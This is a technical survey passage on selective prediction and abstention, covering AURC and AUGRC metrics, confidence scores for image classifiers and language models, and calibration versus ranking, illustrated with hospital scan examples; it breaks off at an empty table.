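*UtilityBench* (2026) points out that AURC and AUGRC ignore how serious each error is when they only count errors. If a missed disease and a false alarm are at ranks 4 and 9, the AURC with 0/1 loss is 0.131 in either order. With a loss of 10 for the missed disease and 1 for the false alarm, the AURC is 1.12 if the missed disease is at rank 4 and 0.32 if it is at rank 9. AURC and AUGRC can both use such a loss in place of 0/1 loss, but AUROC cannot.

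### How far to trust a measured area

An AURC from a test set is an estimate of the value for the whole population of inputs. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive that value as an ordinary average of losses with weights:

$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1 - G(x))\;\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $G(x)$ is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$. The weight is 0.69 at the median and 4.6 for an input at the 99th percentile. It averages 1 over all inputs, so AURC redistributes the ordinary risk towards confident predictions.

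Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is biased in general, because a finite sample gives only an approximate value of $G(x)$. The estimate tends to give too little weight to the model's most confident errors. The estimation error shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, so a hospital needs somewhat more than four times as many scans to halve it.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek had proposed a simpler score as a lower bound on the AURC and claimed that twice the score was an upper bound. Zhou and colleagues correct the upper bound claim. With five inputs of which only the most confident is wrong, the AURC is 0.457, which is more than twice the score, 0.4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simpler score estimates AURC poorly, but its formula is the same as the sum used above for AUGRC, so it is a sound measure of AUGRC.

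Comparing two models by AUGRC also takes more labels than comparing them by accuracy. If both models predict the same diagnosis for a scan, the true diagnosis cannot affect which model is more accurate. It can still affect which has the better AUGRC, because the models may rank the scan differently. Kuboyama tested 108 comparisons on nine datasets. The true diagnoses of the inputs on which the models disagreed would have settled every comparison by accuracy but none by AUGRC. The smallest set of labels that determined the winner by AUGRC, even when chosen with hindsight, averaged 56–57% of the test set.

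Published AURC values are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and starts at a coverage of $1/n$, which would give 0.134 for the ten scans. It also warns that pooling predictions from five test folds can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five folds' values. The order chosen for tied scores can also change the result, so *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all orders within each tie.

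The AURC depends even more on the range of coverages. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result, but the source did not state the range, so the area had to be calculated in two ways. For 300 problems at 63% accuracy, a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 0.08 over the full curve, but only about 0.01 if the area stops at a coverage of 73.7%.

### Two reference curves

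The perfect ordering used so far places every right answer before every wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the resulting curve for a classifier with accuracy $a$. Selective accuracy is 1 up to a coverage of $a$, and beyond that it equals $a$ divided by the coverage. The area between this curve and the model's own is the excess AURC.

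No score can achieve this curve when labels are noisy. Scan A from the first section showed a shadow that is a tumour in six patients out of ten. If ten patients have identical scans and the model predicts a tumour for each, no score computed from the scan can rank the six correct predictions ahead of the four wrong ones. Part of the excess AURC therefore comes from chance in the labels, and a better score would not remove it.

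A fairer reference orders inputs by their true conditional risk, the best order that any score computed from the scan can give. The difference between the two references can be large even on fairly easy data. One example is a large set of scans with the same mix of risks as the 100 scans used for Chow's rule, where half had a risk of 0.01 and the rest had risks of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4.

| Ordering | AURC | Normalised AURC, realised correctness as reference | Normalised AURC, true risk as reference |
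|---|---|---|---|
| By realised correctness | 0.005 | 0 | below 0 |
| By true conditional risk | 0.025 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Random | 0.095 | 1 | 1 |

The best possible score has a normalised AURC of 0.22 under the usual definition, so it seems to leave room for improvement. This value would be higher on noisier data, so differences in normalised AURC between datasets can reflect differences in label noise. The choice of reference does not change the ranking of several scores on one classifier and one dataset.

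Paplhám and colleagues use the ordering by true conditional risk as their reference, and estimate that risk from their images with repeated labels. With a single label per image, the estimated risk would be either 0 or 1, and the reference would revert to the ordering by realised correctness. Most test sets have only one label per input, so the unattainable curve remains the usual reference.

### A fixed cost or a fixed coverage

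A hospital uses one threshold, so it needs to know how the model performs at that threshold. Suppose it compares two scores for the same classifier on ten scans. Score P ranks the two errors fourth and ninth, as before, and score Q ranks them seventh and eighth.

| What the hospital has fixed | The number it needs | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 0.8 | selective risk at that coverage | 0.125 | 0.250 |
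| Error limit of 0.05 | highest coverage within the limit | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rejection cost of 0.2 | lowest average cost per scan | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Nothing yet | AURC | 0.131 | 0.082 |

Score Q also has the better AUGRC (0.07 against 0.09) and the better AUROC (0.75 against 0.625). Yet a hospital whose doctors can read exactly two scans in ten should choose score P, because score Q would leave both errors among the eight accepted scans. If the hospital instead has a rejection cost of 0.2, it should choose score Q, accept six scans and reject four.

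The costs in the table use the threshold that turned out best in hindsight. A hospital should choose its threshold first, then measure the average combined cost of errors and rejections on other scans. Ten scans are far too few to estimate any of these numbers reliably.

Some papers now report such values alongside the AURC. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the selective risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9, and *When should we trust the annotation?* gives the coverage at several error limits. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk at the chosen threshold for a particular application, and reserve AUGRC for comparing methods in general.

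An average over coverages is useful when the hospital does not yet know how many scans its doctors will be able to read. At coverage $\phi$, the average cost per scan is the generalised risk plus $(1 - \phi)\,c$, where $c$ is the cost of rejecting a scan. If every coverage is equally likely, this averages to AUGRC + $c/2$, so the score with the lowest AUGRC has the lowest average cost for any $c$. Few hospitals are that uncertain, and one that expects a coverage between 0.7 and 0.9 should average over that range only, using the partial AUGRC that Traub and colleagues suggest.

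## How neural networks and language models produce a confidence score

A network that labels scans already outputs a number that can serve as a confidence score. Its last layer first gives each label $j$ a number $z_j$ of any size, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The softmax response is the largest class probability in the network's softmax output, and it takes no computation beyond the prediction itself. One minus the softmax response is the total uncertainty under 0/1 loss for someone who is certain that the network's probabilities are correct.

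Rounding can spoil this score. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two labels, this happens once the logits differ by more than about 17.3. Two scans with differences of 18 and 30 then get the same score, so the hospital cannot rank them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.86 in 32-bit and 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic. A researcher who finds that a new score beats the softmax response should first check whether rounding explains the difference.

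### Rescaling the logits or using them directly

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. The hospital chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log-loss on labelled scans kept out of training. The rescaled probabilities still estimate total uncertainty from one network, and they are usually better calibrated. Rescaling can change how the scans rank by confidence only when there are more than two labels. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found that it usually improved the ranking in that case.

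The largest logit can also serve as the score, without the softmax. Its defenders argue that the softmax discards the overall size of the logits, which could help to detect objects of a kind that the network has never seen. But the largest logit leaves out the logits of the competing labels. Suppose one scan has logits of 10 and 9.5, and another has logits of 6 and 1. The largest logit ranks the first scan higher, although its softmax response is 0.62 and the second scan's is 0.99. The largest logit does not estimate the probability of an error, and in Jaeger and colleagues' tests of convolutional networks on ordinary test data, it never beat the softmax response.

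### Averaging over dropout runs or several networks

Geifman and El-Yaniv used Monte Carlo dropout to compute a score by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measuring the variance of the output for the most probable label. This variance does not measure total uncertainty. If every run gives a scan a tumour probability of 0.5, the variance is zero and the scan ranks among the safest, although the label is wrong for half of such scans.

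In their 2017 experiments, the variance and the softmax response had nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet, the variance did much worse than the softmax response.

Averaging the probabilities from the runs makes better use of them, because the average approximates the posterior predictive distribution. Jaeger and colleagues averaged 50 runs and used the largest averaged probability as the confidence score. With convolutional networks, this score gave a lower AURC than the softmax response on all six datasets, partly because the averaged predictions were also more accurate.

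Galil and colleagues found the opposite. In 30 runs on ImageNet classifiers, both the AUROC and the selective performance consistently fell. Their score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which also depends on how the model spreads probability over labels it would never choose. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so this mismatch with 0/1 loss may explain part of the difference. In Jaeger and colleagues' results, entropy was clearly worse than the largest averaged probability on CIFAR-100 but only slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

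A deep ensemble replaces the runs with $M$ separately trained networks, so training and using it takes about $M$ times as much computation. The largest averaged probability is again an estimate of one minus total uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg regard deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, and attribute this to the variety of solutions that networks reach from different starting points. They also review versions that need less computation, in which the networks share every layer except the last.

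### Networks that learn when to abstain

SelectiveNet (2019) trains the classifier and the selection function together for a required coverage $\omega$. Several layers process the scan, and three small output parts, called heads, use the result. The prediction head outputs label probabilities $s(x)$, the selection head outputs a number $k(x)$ between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary head outputs a second set of label probabilities $v(x)$. In the form that Pugnana and colleagues give, with some letters changed, the training loss is

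$$\eta\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(x), y)\,k(x)]}{\phi} + \rho\,\max(0,\, \omega - \phi)^2\right) + (1 - \eta)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(v(x), y)], \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}[k(x)],$$

where $\ell$ is the log-loss. The fraction is the selective risk, except that $k(x)$ can accept a scan partially, which lets the network learn by small adjustments. The second term penalises coverage below $\omega$, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. The last term makes the auxiliary head predict every scan. Without it, the shared layers would learn nothing from scans with $k(x) = 0$. The weight $\eta$ balances the two aims.

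Suppose four scans have log-losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the required coverage is 0.75, and $\rho$ is 10.

| Scans accepted | Coverage | Average log-loss | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| First three | 0.75 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.133 |
| First two | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.625 | 0.725 |

Rejecting the fourth scan greatly lowers the sum. Rejecting the third as well would reduce the average log-loss by only 0.033 but add a penalty of 0.625.

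The derivative with respect to $k(x)$ shows what the selection head learns. Let $R$ be the value of the fraction. When coverage is below $\omega$, raising $k(x)$ lowers the loss exactly if the expected log-loss at $x$ is below

$$R + 2\rho\,\phi\,(\omega - \phi).$$

Training therefore pushes $k(x)$ towards 1 when the conditional risk is below this value and towards 0 when it is above. The optimal rule for a required coverage also thresholds conditional risk, but with 0/1 loss instead of log-loss. The selection head mainly learns which side of the threshold a scan is on, and training does little to make it rank scans on the same side. A hospital that changes its required coverage therefore has to train another SelectiveNet.

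Deep Gamblers adds an output for abstaining to the ordinary labels. Its training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(s_y(x) + \tfrac{1}{o}\,s_{\text{abstain}}(x)\Big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the true label. (Pugnana and colleagues print it without the minus sign.) The network divides a stake of 1 among the labels and a reserve, and gets back only a fraction $1/o$ of the reserve. With two labels and $o$ between 1 and 2, one can solve for the best division. If the more probable label has probability $p$, the best reserve is $o(1 - p)/(o - 1)$, or 1 if this is larger. For $o = 1.5$, the reserve is 0.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.9 when $p$ is 0.7. The abstention output is then total uncertainty multiplied by a constant, so a perfectly trained network would rank these scans just as the softmax response does.

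Self-adaptive training also adds an abstention output, but it changes the labels during training. After the first passes through the data, the target for each scan becomes a weighted average of its previous target and the network's probabilities. If the network keeps giving a scan's recorded label a low probability, the target for that label falls, and the loss puts more weight on the abstention output.

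ConfidNet leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to predict, by least squares, the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the probability of a tumour is 0.6 and the classifier outputs 0.6, the average target is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This is one minus the Brier version of total uncertainty, whereas the probability of being right is 0.6. The two scores rank inputs in the same order when there are two labels, but not always when there are more.

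### What the large comparisons found

Jaeger and colleagues compared these scores on photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), groups of ImageNet classes (BREEDS), tissue slides (CAMELYON), house numbers (SVHN) and the two CIFAR collections. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks on ordinary test data.

| Score | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
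|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Largest logit | 90.2 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 87.6 | 6.38 | 5.49 |
| Largest probability, averaged over dropout runs | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention output | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| Deep Gamblers, largest averaged probability | 54.8 | 7.05 | 4.30 | 66.3 | 5.29 | 4.63 |

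The last two rows use the same training method, but the averaged probability beats the abstention output on five of the six datasets, so Deep Gamblers seems to help mostly by producing a better classifier. On the tissue slides, both learned scores more than halved the AURC of the softmax response, though results varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of their usual five. On the wildlife photographs, however, ConfidNet more than doubled the AURC, so its success on one dataset doesn't reliably predict how it will do on another.

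The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues is broader, covering 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They set seven target coverages between 0.70 and 0.99, and divided each error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common label. The table shows this relative error for problems with more than two labels.

| Method | Coverage 0.99 | Coverage 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
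| Ensemble of ten networks, average softmax response | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, softmax response | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Least-squares prediction of the loss | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble had the best average rank at every coverage, but its lead was not statistically significant over the other methods in the leading group, which contained 8 to 14 methods depending on the setting. The ensemble's score does not account for disagreement among its ten networks about the label. It therefore differs from the largest averaged probability only on inputs where the networks choose different labels.

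Franc and colleagues proved that the last method in the table recovers a proper score from unlimited data. With limited data, rejecting 30% of the inputs did not reduce its errors. This may be partly because the method trains the classifier on only half of the training set and uses the other half to learn the score.

On seven two-label datasets where one label was rare, most methods mainly rejected inputs with the rare label. For 11 of the 18 methods, at a coverage of 0.70, the rare label's share of the accepted inputs was less than half its share of the data. Only two methods avoided mainly rejecting the rare label, and both were designed to preserve the classifier's ability to separate the two labels.

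Galil and colleagues applied the same score, the softmax response, to 523 published ImageNet classifiers. One large vision transformer reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage, but EfficientNet-V2-XL, also a large network, did not reach 95% at any coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL still had a higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than a smaller vision transformer that exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. Of the training methods they compared, distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another, improved the AUROC most. A hospital may therefore gain more from choosing a different network than from replacing the softmax response.

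*CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower study of which inputs a learned selector should reject. It uses simulated videos of pairs of tiny membrane sacs that may be joined by a thin, often invisible neck. The model predicts each next frame twice, once as if the sacs were joined and once as if they were separate, and abstains if the two predictions are about equally good. At 80% coverage, its selective risk was 3.80%, almost the same as the 3.82% of a deep ensemble, but slightly more of its rejections were truly ambiguous videos. The simulator supplied the labels for "ambiguous", and a hospital would not have such labels.

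### The probability of a sentence

A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a softmax for each one. The probability of an answer $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$ is the product

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

This score takes no computation beyond generating the answer, but it requires the company that runs the model to provide the token probabilities. It estimates how often the model would give the answer in exactly the same words, which differs from how often the answer is right.

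A language model can assign different probabilities to two answers with the same meaning just because one is longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36, and a longer answer has a lower one. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95 for both answers, but it is not the probability of any event.

A language model also splits the probability of a single meaning across different wordings. Suppose the model is asked which organ produces insulin and gives only four answers.

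| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "The liver" | 0.35 |
| "Pancreas" | 0.30 |
| "The pancreas" | 0.25 |
| "Insulin comes from the pancreas" | 0.10 |

The most probable wording is wrong, although the model names the pancreas with a probability of 0.65. Adding up the probabilities of wordings that give the same answer solves this problem, but 0.65 is still the probability that the model gives this answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. If a myth is common in the training text, the model may repeat it with a probability of 0.9. If the model first writes out its reasoning, the final answer may have a probability close to 1 simply because the reasoning already contains it.

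### Agreement between sampled answers

A system can't list every possible wording, so it samples perhaps ten answers and groups them by meaning, as described earlier. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities. It is the log-loss version of total uncertainty, computed over meanings. In the insulin example, the entropy is 0.65 nats for the two organs and 1.31 nats for the four wordings. If the only aim is to give as few wrong answers as possible, the matching score is one minus the probability of the largest group, which in this example is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

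A related score needs no grouping and is one minus the average similarity across all pairs of sampled answers. If similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and the two meanings have probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, the expected score is 1 − 0.65² − 0.35² = 0.455, which is the Brier version of total uncertainty. All these scores multiply the computation needed to answer by the number of samples.

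They fail when a model repeats the same mistake. If all ten answers are "the liver", every score based on agreement reports no uncertainty. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare the model's answers with those of other models. Their total uncertainty is

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\text{average similarity between the model's answers and those of model } i\big).$$

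If the set contains five models, including the one under test, and the other four always answer "the pancreas", the average similarity is 1/5 and total uncertainty rises from 0 to 0.8. When every similarity is either 0 or 1, and the average over the five models gives the true probabilities, this score is the expected error rate of a randomly sampled answer. It is therefore close to the total uncertainty of an ensemble for a system that picks its answer at random. The score stays low when all five models repeat the same myth.

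Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. To keep computation equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five. The score based on several models was better for detecting errors and for deciding when to abstain. Using several models helped most when a model's own answers agreed closely, and on tasks with one correct answer. Another language model judged which answers were right, so its mistakes affect these results.

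### Confidence that the model states

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it to write one after its answer. This takes only a few more tokens and requires no access to the model's probabilities. Nothing in the calculation makes this number match the chance that the answer is right, so its usefulness depends on how developers trained the model.

One training method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the squared difference between this value and the stated confidence $s$. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is

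$$q - \big[q(1 - s)^2 + (1 - q)s^2\big] = q^2 - (s - q)^2.$$

The best number to state is $s = q$, so this reward trains the model to estimate its probability of being right.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, instead reward the model for how its stated confidence ranks its answers. They sort a batch of answers by confidence and give each a weight, which the model gains if the answer is right and loses if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08 from least to most confident. The AURC weights errors by the same factors, so the total reward is highest when the right answers have the highest confidence. In practice the batch has 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions.

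The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on questions that require combining several facts. Each stated confidence in the table is an average over either the questions that all three trained versions got right or the questions that all three got wrong. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage |
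|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| With the squared difference | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| With the weights from the AURC | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

The first reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, and the model outputs near-certain confidence for every answer. The second reward produces the best calibration, while the third produces the best ranking of answers by confidence.

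The weights also create a questionable incentive to state extreme confidence. An answer that is right with probability $q$ has an expected reward of its weight times $2q - 1$. Considered alone, its expected reward is highest at the top of the order when $q$ exceeds 0.5, and at the bottom when $q$ is below 0.5. A model that fully followed this incentive would state the same maximum confidence for an answer with $q = 0.6$ as for one with $q = 0.99$, so no confidence threshold could separate them.

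The model had not reached that point when Luo and colleagues gave it medical examination questions and set a target accuracy of 75%. They chose the threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another 1,273. The model trained with the squared difference answered 1.4% of these (about 18 questions) and got 72.2% of its answers right. Luo and colleagues' own model answered 3.0% (about 38) and got 78.9% right. These are too few answers to establish a difference in accuracy, and a hospital using either model would still need its doctors to answer at least 97% of the questions.

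## Calibration, ranking and what each decides

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, one reward produced the best calibration and another produced the best ranking. A hospital that can improve only one needs to know whether its decisions depend on calibration or ranking.

Suppose the model labels half of the scans correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, but reports a confidence of 0.7 for every scan. It gets 70% of all the labels right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. With a rejection cost of $c = 0.2$, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8. It therefore rejects every scan, at an average cost of 0.2. The best rule accepts the easier half and rejects the harder half, which costs

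$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15.$$

With $c = 0.4$ the model makes the opposite mistake and accepts every scan. Its average loss is 0.3, while the best rule's is 0.25. The score leads to the best decisions only when $c$ is below 0.1 or above 0.5, because the same decision is then best for both halves.

### What calibration guarantees

A calibrated score gives the best rule among those that use only the score. For scans with confidence $t$, accepting has an average loss of $1 - t$ and rejecting has a loss of $c$, so the best rule accepts when $1 - t \le c$. At a fixed coverage, the best such rule accepts the scans with the highest confidence. In the example, every scan has the same score, so no rule based on the score can have an average loss below 0.2.

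Rejecting scans based on the model's total uncertainty $u(x)$ matches the best rule over all inputs only if $u(x)$ is on the same side of $c$ as the true conditional risk $r(x)$ for every scan. Even a poorly calibrated score can meet this condition.

The Bayesian argument for total uncertainty assumes that the model's probabilities match reality. This assumption is much stronger than calibration, which a hospital can achieve by reporting the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every scan.

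### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much the true probability of a right label varies among inputs with the same score. Let $q(x) = 1 - r(x)$ be that probability, $\bar q(s)$ its average over all inputs with score $s$, and $z$ equal to 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average squared error of the score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - z)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s - \bar q(s))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar q(s) - q(x))^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q(x)(1 - q(x))\big]}_{\text{chance}}.$$

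For the model that always reports 0.7, this is 0.21 = 0 + 0.04 + 0.17. The usual check compares confidence with accuracy, so it measures only the first term and cannot detect the grouping loss.

The grouping loss limits the extra cost to the hospital of using a calibrated score instead of each scan's own risk $r(x)$. If a group of scans with the same score has an average risk of $m$, the best single decision for the group costs $\min(m, c)$ per scan, while the best separate decisions cost the average of $\min(r(x), c)$. Since $\min(a, b) = \tfrac12(a + b - |a - b|)$, the difference is at most half the average distance between $r(x)$ and $m$. The extra cost is therefore at most half the square root of the grouping loss. Here that limit is 0.1, and the model's extra cost reaches it at $c = 0.3$.

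### Calibration in many subgroups

Suppose the easier scans come from a new machine and the harder ones from an old machine. The score of 0.7 is calibrated overall but not for either machine, since the model is right on 90% of scans from the new machine and 50% from the old one. If the hospital estimates the model's accuracy separately for each machine, it can replace 0.7 with 0.9 and 0.5, and the grouping loss falls to zero.

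Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated in every subgroup from a large collection. Rabanser and Papernot give a measure of violations, which for a confidence score becomes

$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{C}} \Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(z - s(x))\,w(x)\big]\Big|.$$

Each function $w$ in the collection $\mathcal{C}$ defines a subgroup. For example, $w$ can be 1 for scans from the new machine and 0 for the rest. The measure multiplies the error in each subgroup by the subgroup's size, which gives 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1 for the new machine. A score that is wrong by 0.3 for 1% of patients therefore adds only 0.003, so a hospital that cares about small groups should also check the error within each one.

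If the collection were rich enough to separate every kind of scan, a multicalibrated score would equal $q(x)$. The amount of labelled data limits how rich the collection can be. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, so a hospital with 5,000 labelled scans has, on average, fewer than five for each.

### A fixed cost and a fixed coverage

With a fixed rejection cost, the score has to be accurate enough near the threshold to put each scan on the right side, whereas only the order of the scans matters when coverage is fixed. The table compares four scores on the same two halves.

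| Confidence, easier half | Confidence, harder half | Calibrated | Average cost with $c = 0.2$ | Selective risk at a coverage of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | yes | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | yes | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | no | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The score in the last row ranks the scans correctly, so it is ideal for a hospital whose doctors can read half of them. For a hospital with $c = 0.2$, it is the worst of the four, because both of its values exceed 0.8 and the model accepts every scan.

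A score can also suit a fixed cost but not a fixed coverage. Suppose the true probability is 0.95 for half of the easier scans and 0.85 for the other half, but the model outputs 0.82 and 0.90 respectively. With $c = 0.2$, it correctly accepts both halves. But if the hospital wants a coverage of 0.25, the model accepts the wrong quarter of the scans, and the selective risk is 0.15 instead of 0.05.

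Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model B is badly calibrated, yet an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions never acts on a wrong one.

Galil and colleagues use the example to argue that common measures miss model B's advantage, but whether B has one depends on the rejection cost $c$. The expected loss per prediction is 0.05 if the investor always follows model A, and $0.6c$ if the investor follows only model B's confident predictions, so B is better only when $c$ is below about 0.083. An investor who loses little by skipping a trade should choose B, while a hospital with $c = 0.2$ would choose a model like A. To benefit from B, someone must also discover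 from labelled examples that its predictions with confidence 0.6 are always correct, because the usual threshold of $1 - c$ would reject all its predictions at any $c$ below 0.4.

### What recalibration changes

A hospital can recalibrate a trained model's score by applying a function to it. If the function is strictly increasing, the scans stay in the same order, so at a fixed coverage the model accepts the same scans. But with a fixed cost, recalibration can change many decisions. Mapping 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.85 to 0.5 lowers the average cost in the last row of the table from 0.30 to 0.15. Moving the threshold on the original score from 0.8 to 0.9 would have the same effect.

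Some recalibration methods are not strictly increasing. Histogram binning replaces all scores in an interval with one value, which creates ties, so the choice among tied scans has to be random. Vector scaling adjusts the logits of different labels by different amounts, so it can change the order of the scans. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using either method for abstention and cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which both consistently lowered the AUROC. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser had listed both methods among the ways to improve the ranking.

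The formula for the largest probability shows why temperature scaling can reorder inputs only when there are more than two labels. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $T$ the temperature, that probability is

$$s_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \max} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)/T}}.$$

With two labels the sum has one term, so the input with the larger difference between its logits ranks higher at every temperature. With three labels, Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

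| Logits | Confidence, $T = 1$ | Confidence, $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −3, −3) | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| (0, −0.1, −3) | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a low temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the difference between the two largest logits, which is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. At a high temperature, the ranking depends on how far the largest logit is above the average of the others. That distance is 1 for the first input and 1.55 for the second, so the order reverses.

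Rabanser and Papernot expect such reversals to be rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because two inputs that change places at $T = 1.4$ remain reversed at $T = 1.5$. The number of reversals therefore depends on how many pairs change places anywhere between 1 and the chosen temperature, which only experiments can determine.

### Does better calibration make the ranking worse?

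*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. The paper mainly tests methods that change how a network learns. Mixup, for example, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already predicts well. The table shows results for one network on CIFAR-10.

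| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 | 9.94 |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 | 15.05 |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 10.70 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 0.50% | 0.938 | 5.57 |

Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, worsened the results most, lowering the AUROC to 0.819 and raising the AURC to 24.50. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-100, where mixup slightly improved the AURC of three of the four networks. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about calibration methods and extends it to methods for detecting inputs from unknown classes.

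Zhu and colleagues say the damage occurs because these methods lower the network's confidence on all inputs, including easy ones, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. They support this with the calibration error on right answers alone, which rises under mixup and label smoothing. That measure is a poor guide because it is one minus the average confidence on right answers, so even a score equal to the true probability would do badly on it when the data are noisy. The increased overlap between the confidence of right and wrong answers is better evidence.

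Calibration and ranking do not conflict in principle, since $q(x)$ itself is perfectly calibrated and ranks inputs in the best order. In practice, Zhu and colleagues' own method, shown in the last row of the table, improved all three measures. It averages the network's weights over the course of training and favours weights for which small changes barely raise the loss.

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improves how well ImageNet classifiers rank their predictions, even though it sometimes makes calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues found that it slightly worsened error detection when they chose $T$ on validation images, and that even the best $T$ for the test images hardly helped. The papers disagree only about temperature scaling, which rescales the outputs of a finished network. Most of the harm that Zhu and colleagues found came from training the network differently.

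Part of the difference may come from the number of labels, since ImageNet's 1,000 allow far more reordering than the 10 or 100 in the CIFAR datasets. Many published ImageNet networks were also trained with label smoothing or mixup, so temperature scaling may undo some of the harm those methods cause. Neither paper tests these explanations.

Rabanser compared four methods on CIFAR-100 with three networks. Each entry gives the excess AURC, then the calibration error.

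| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
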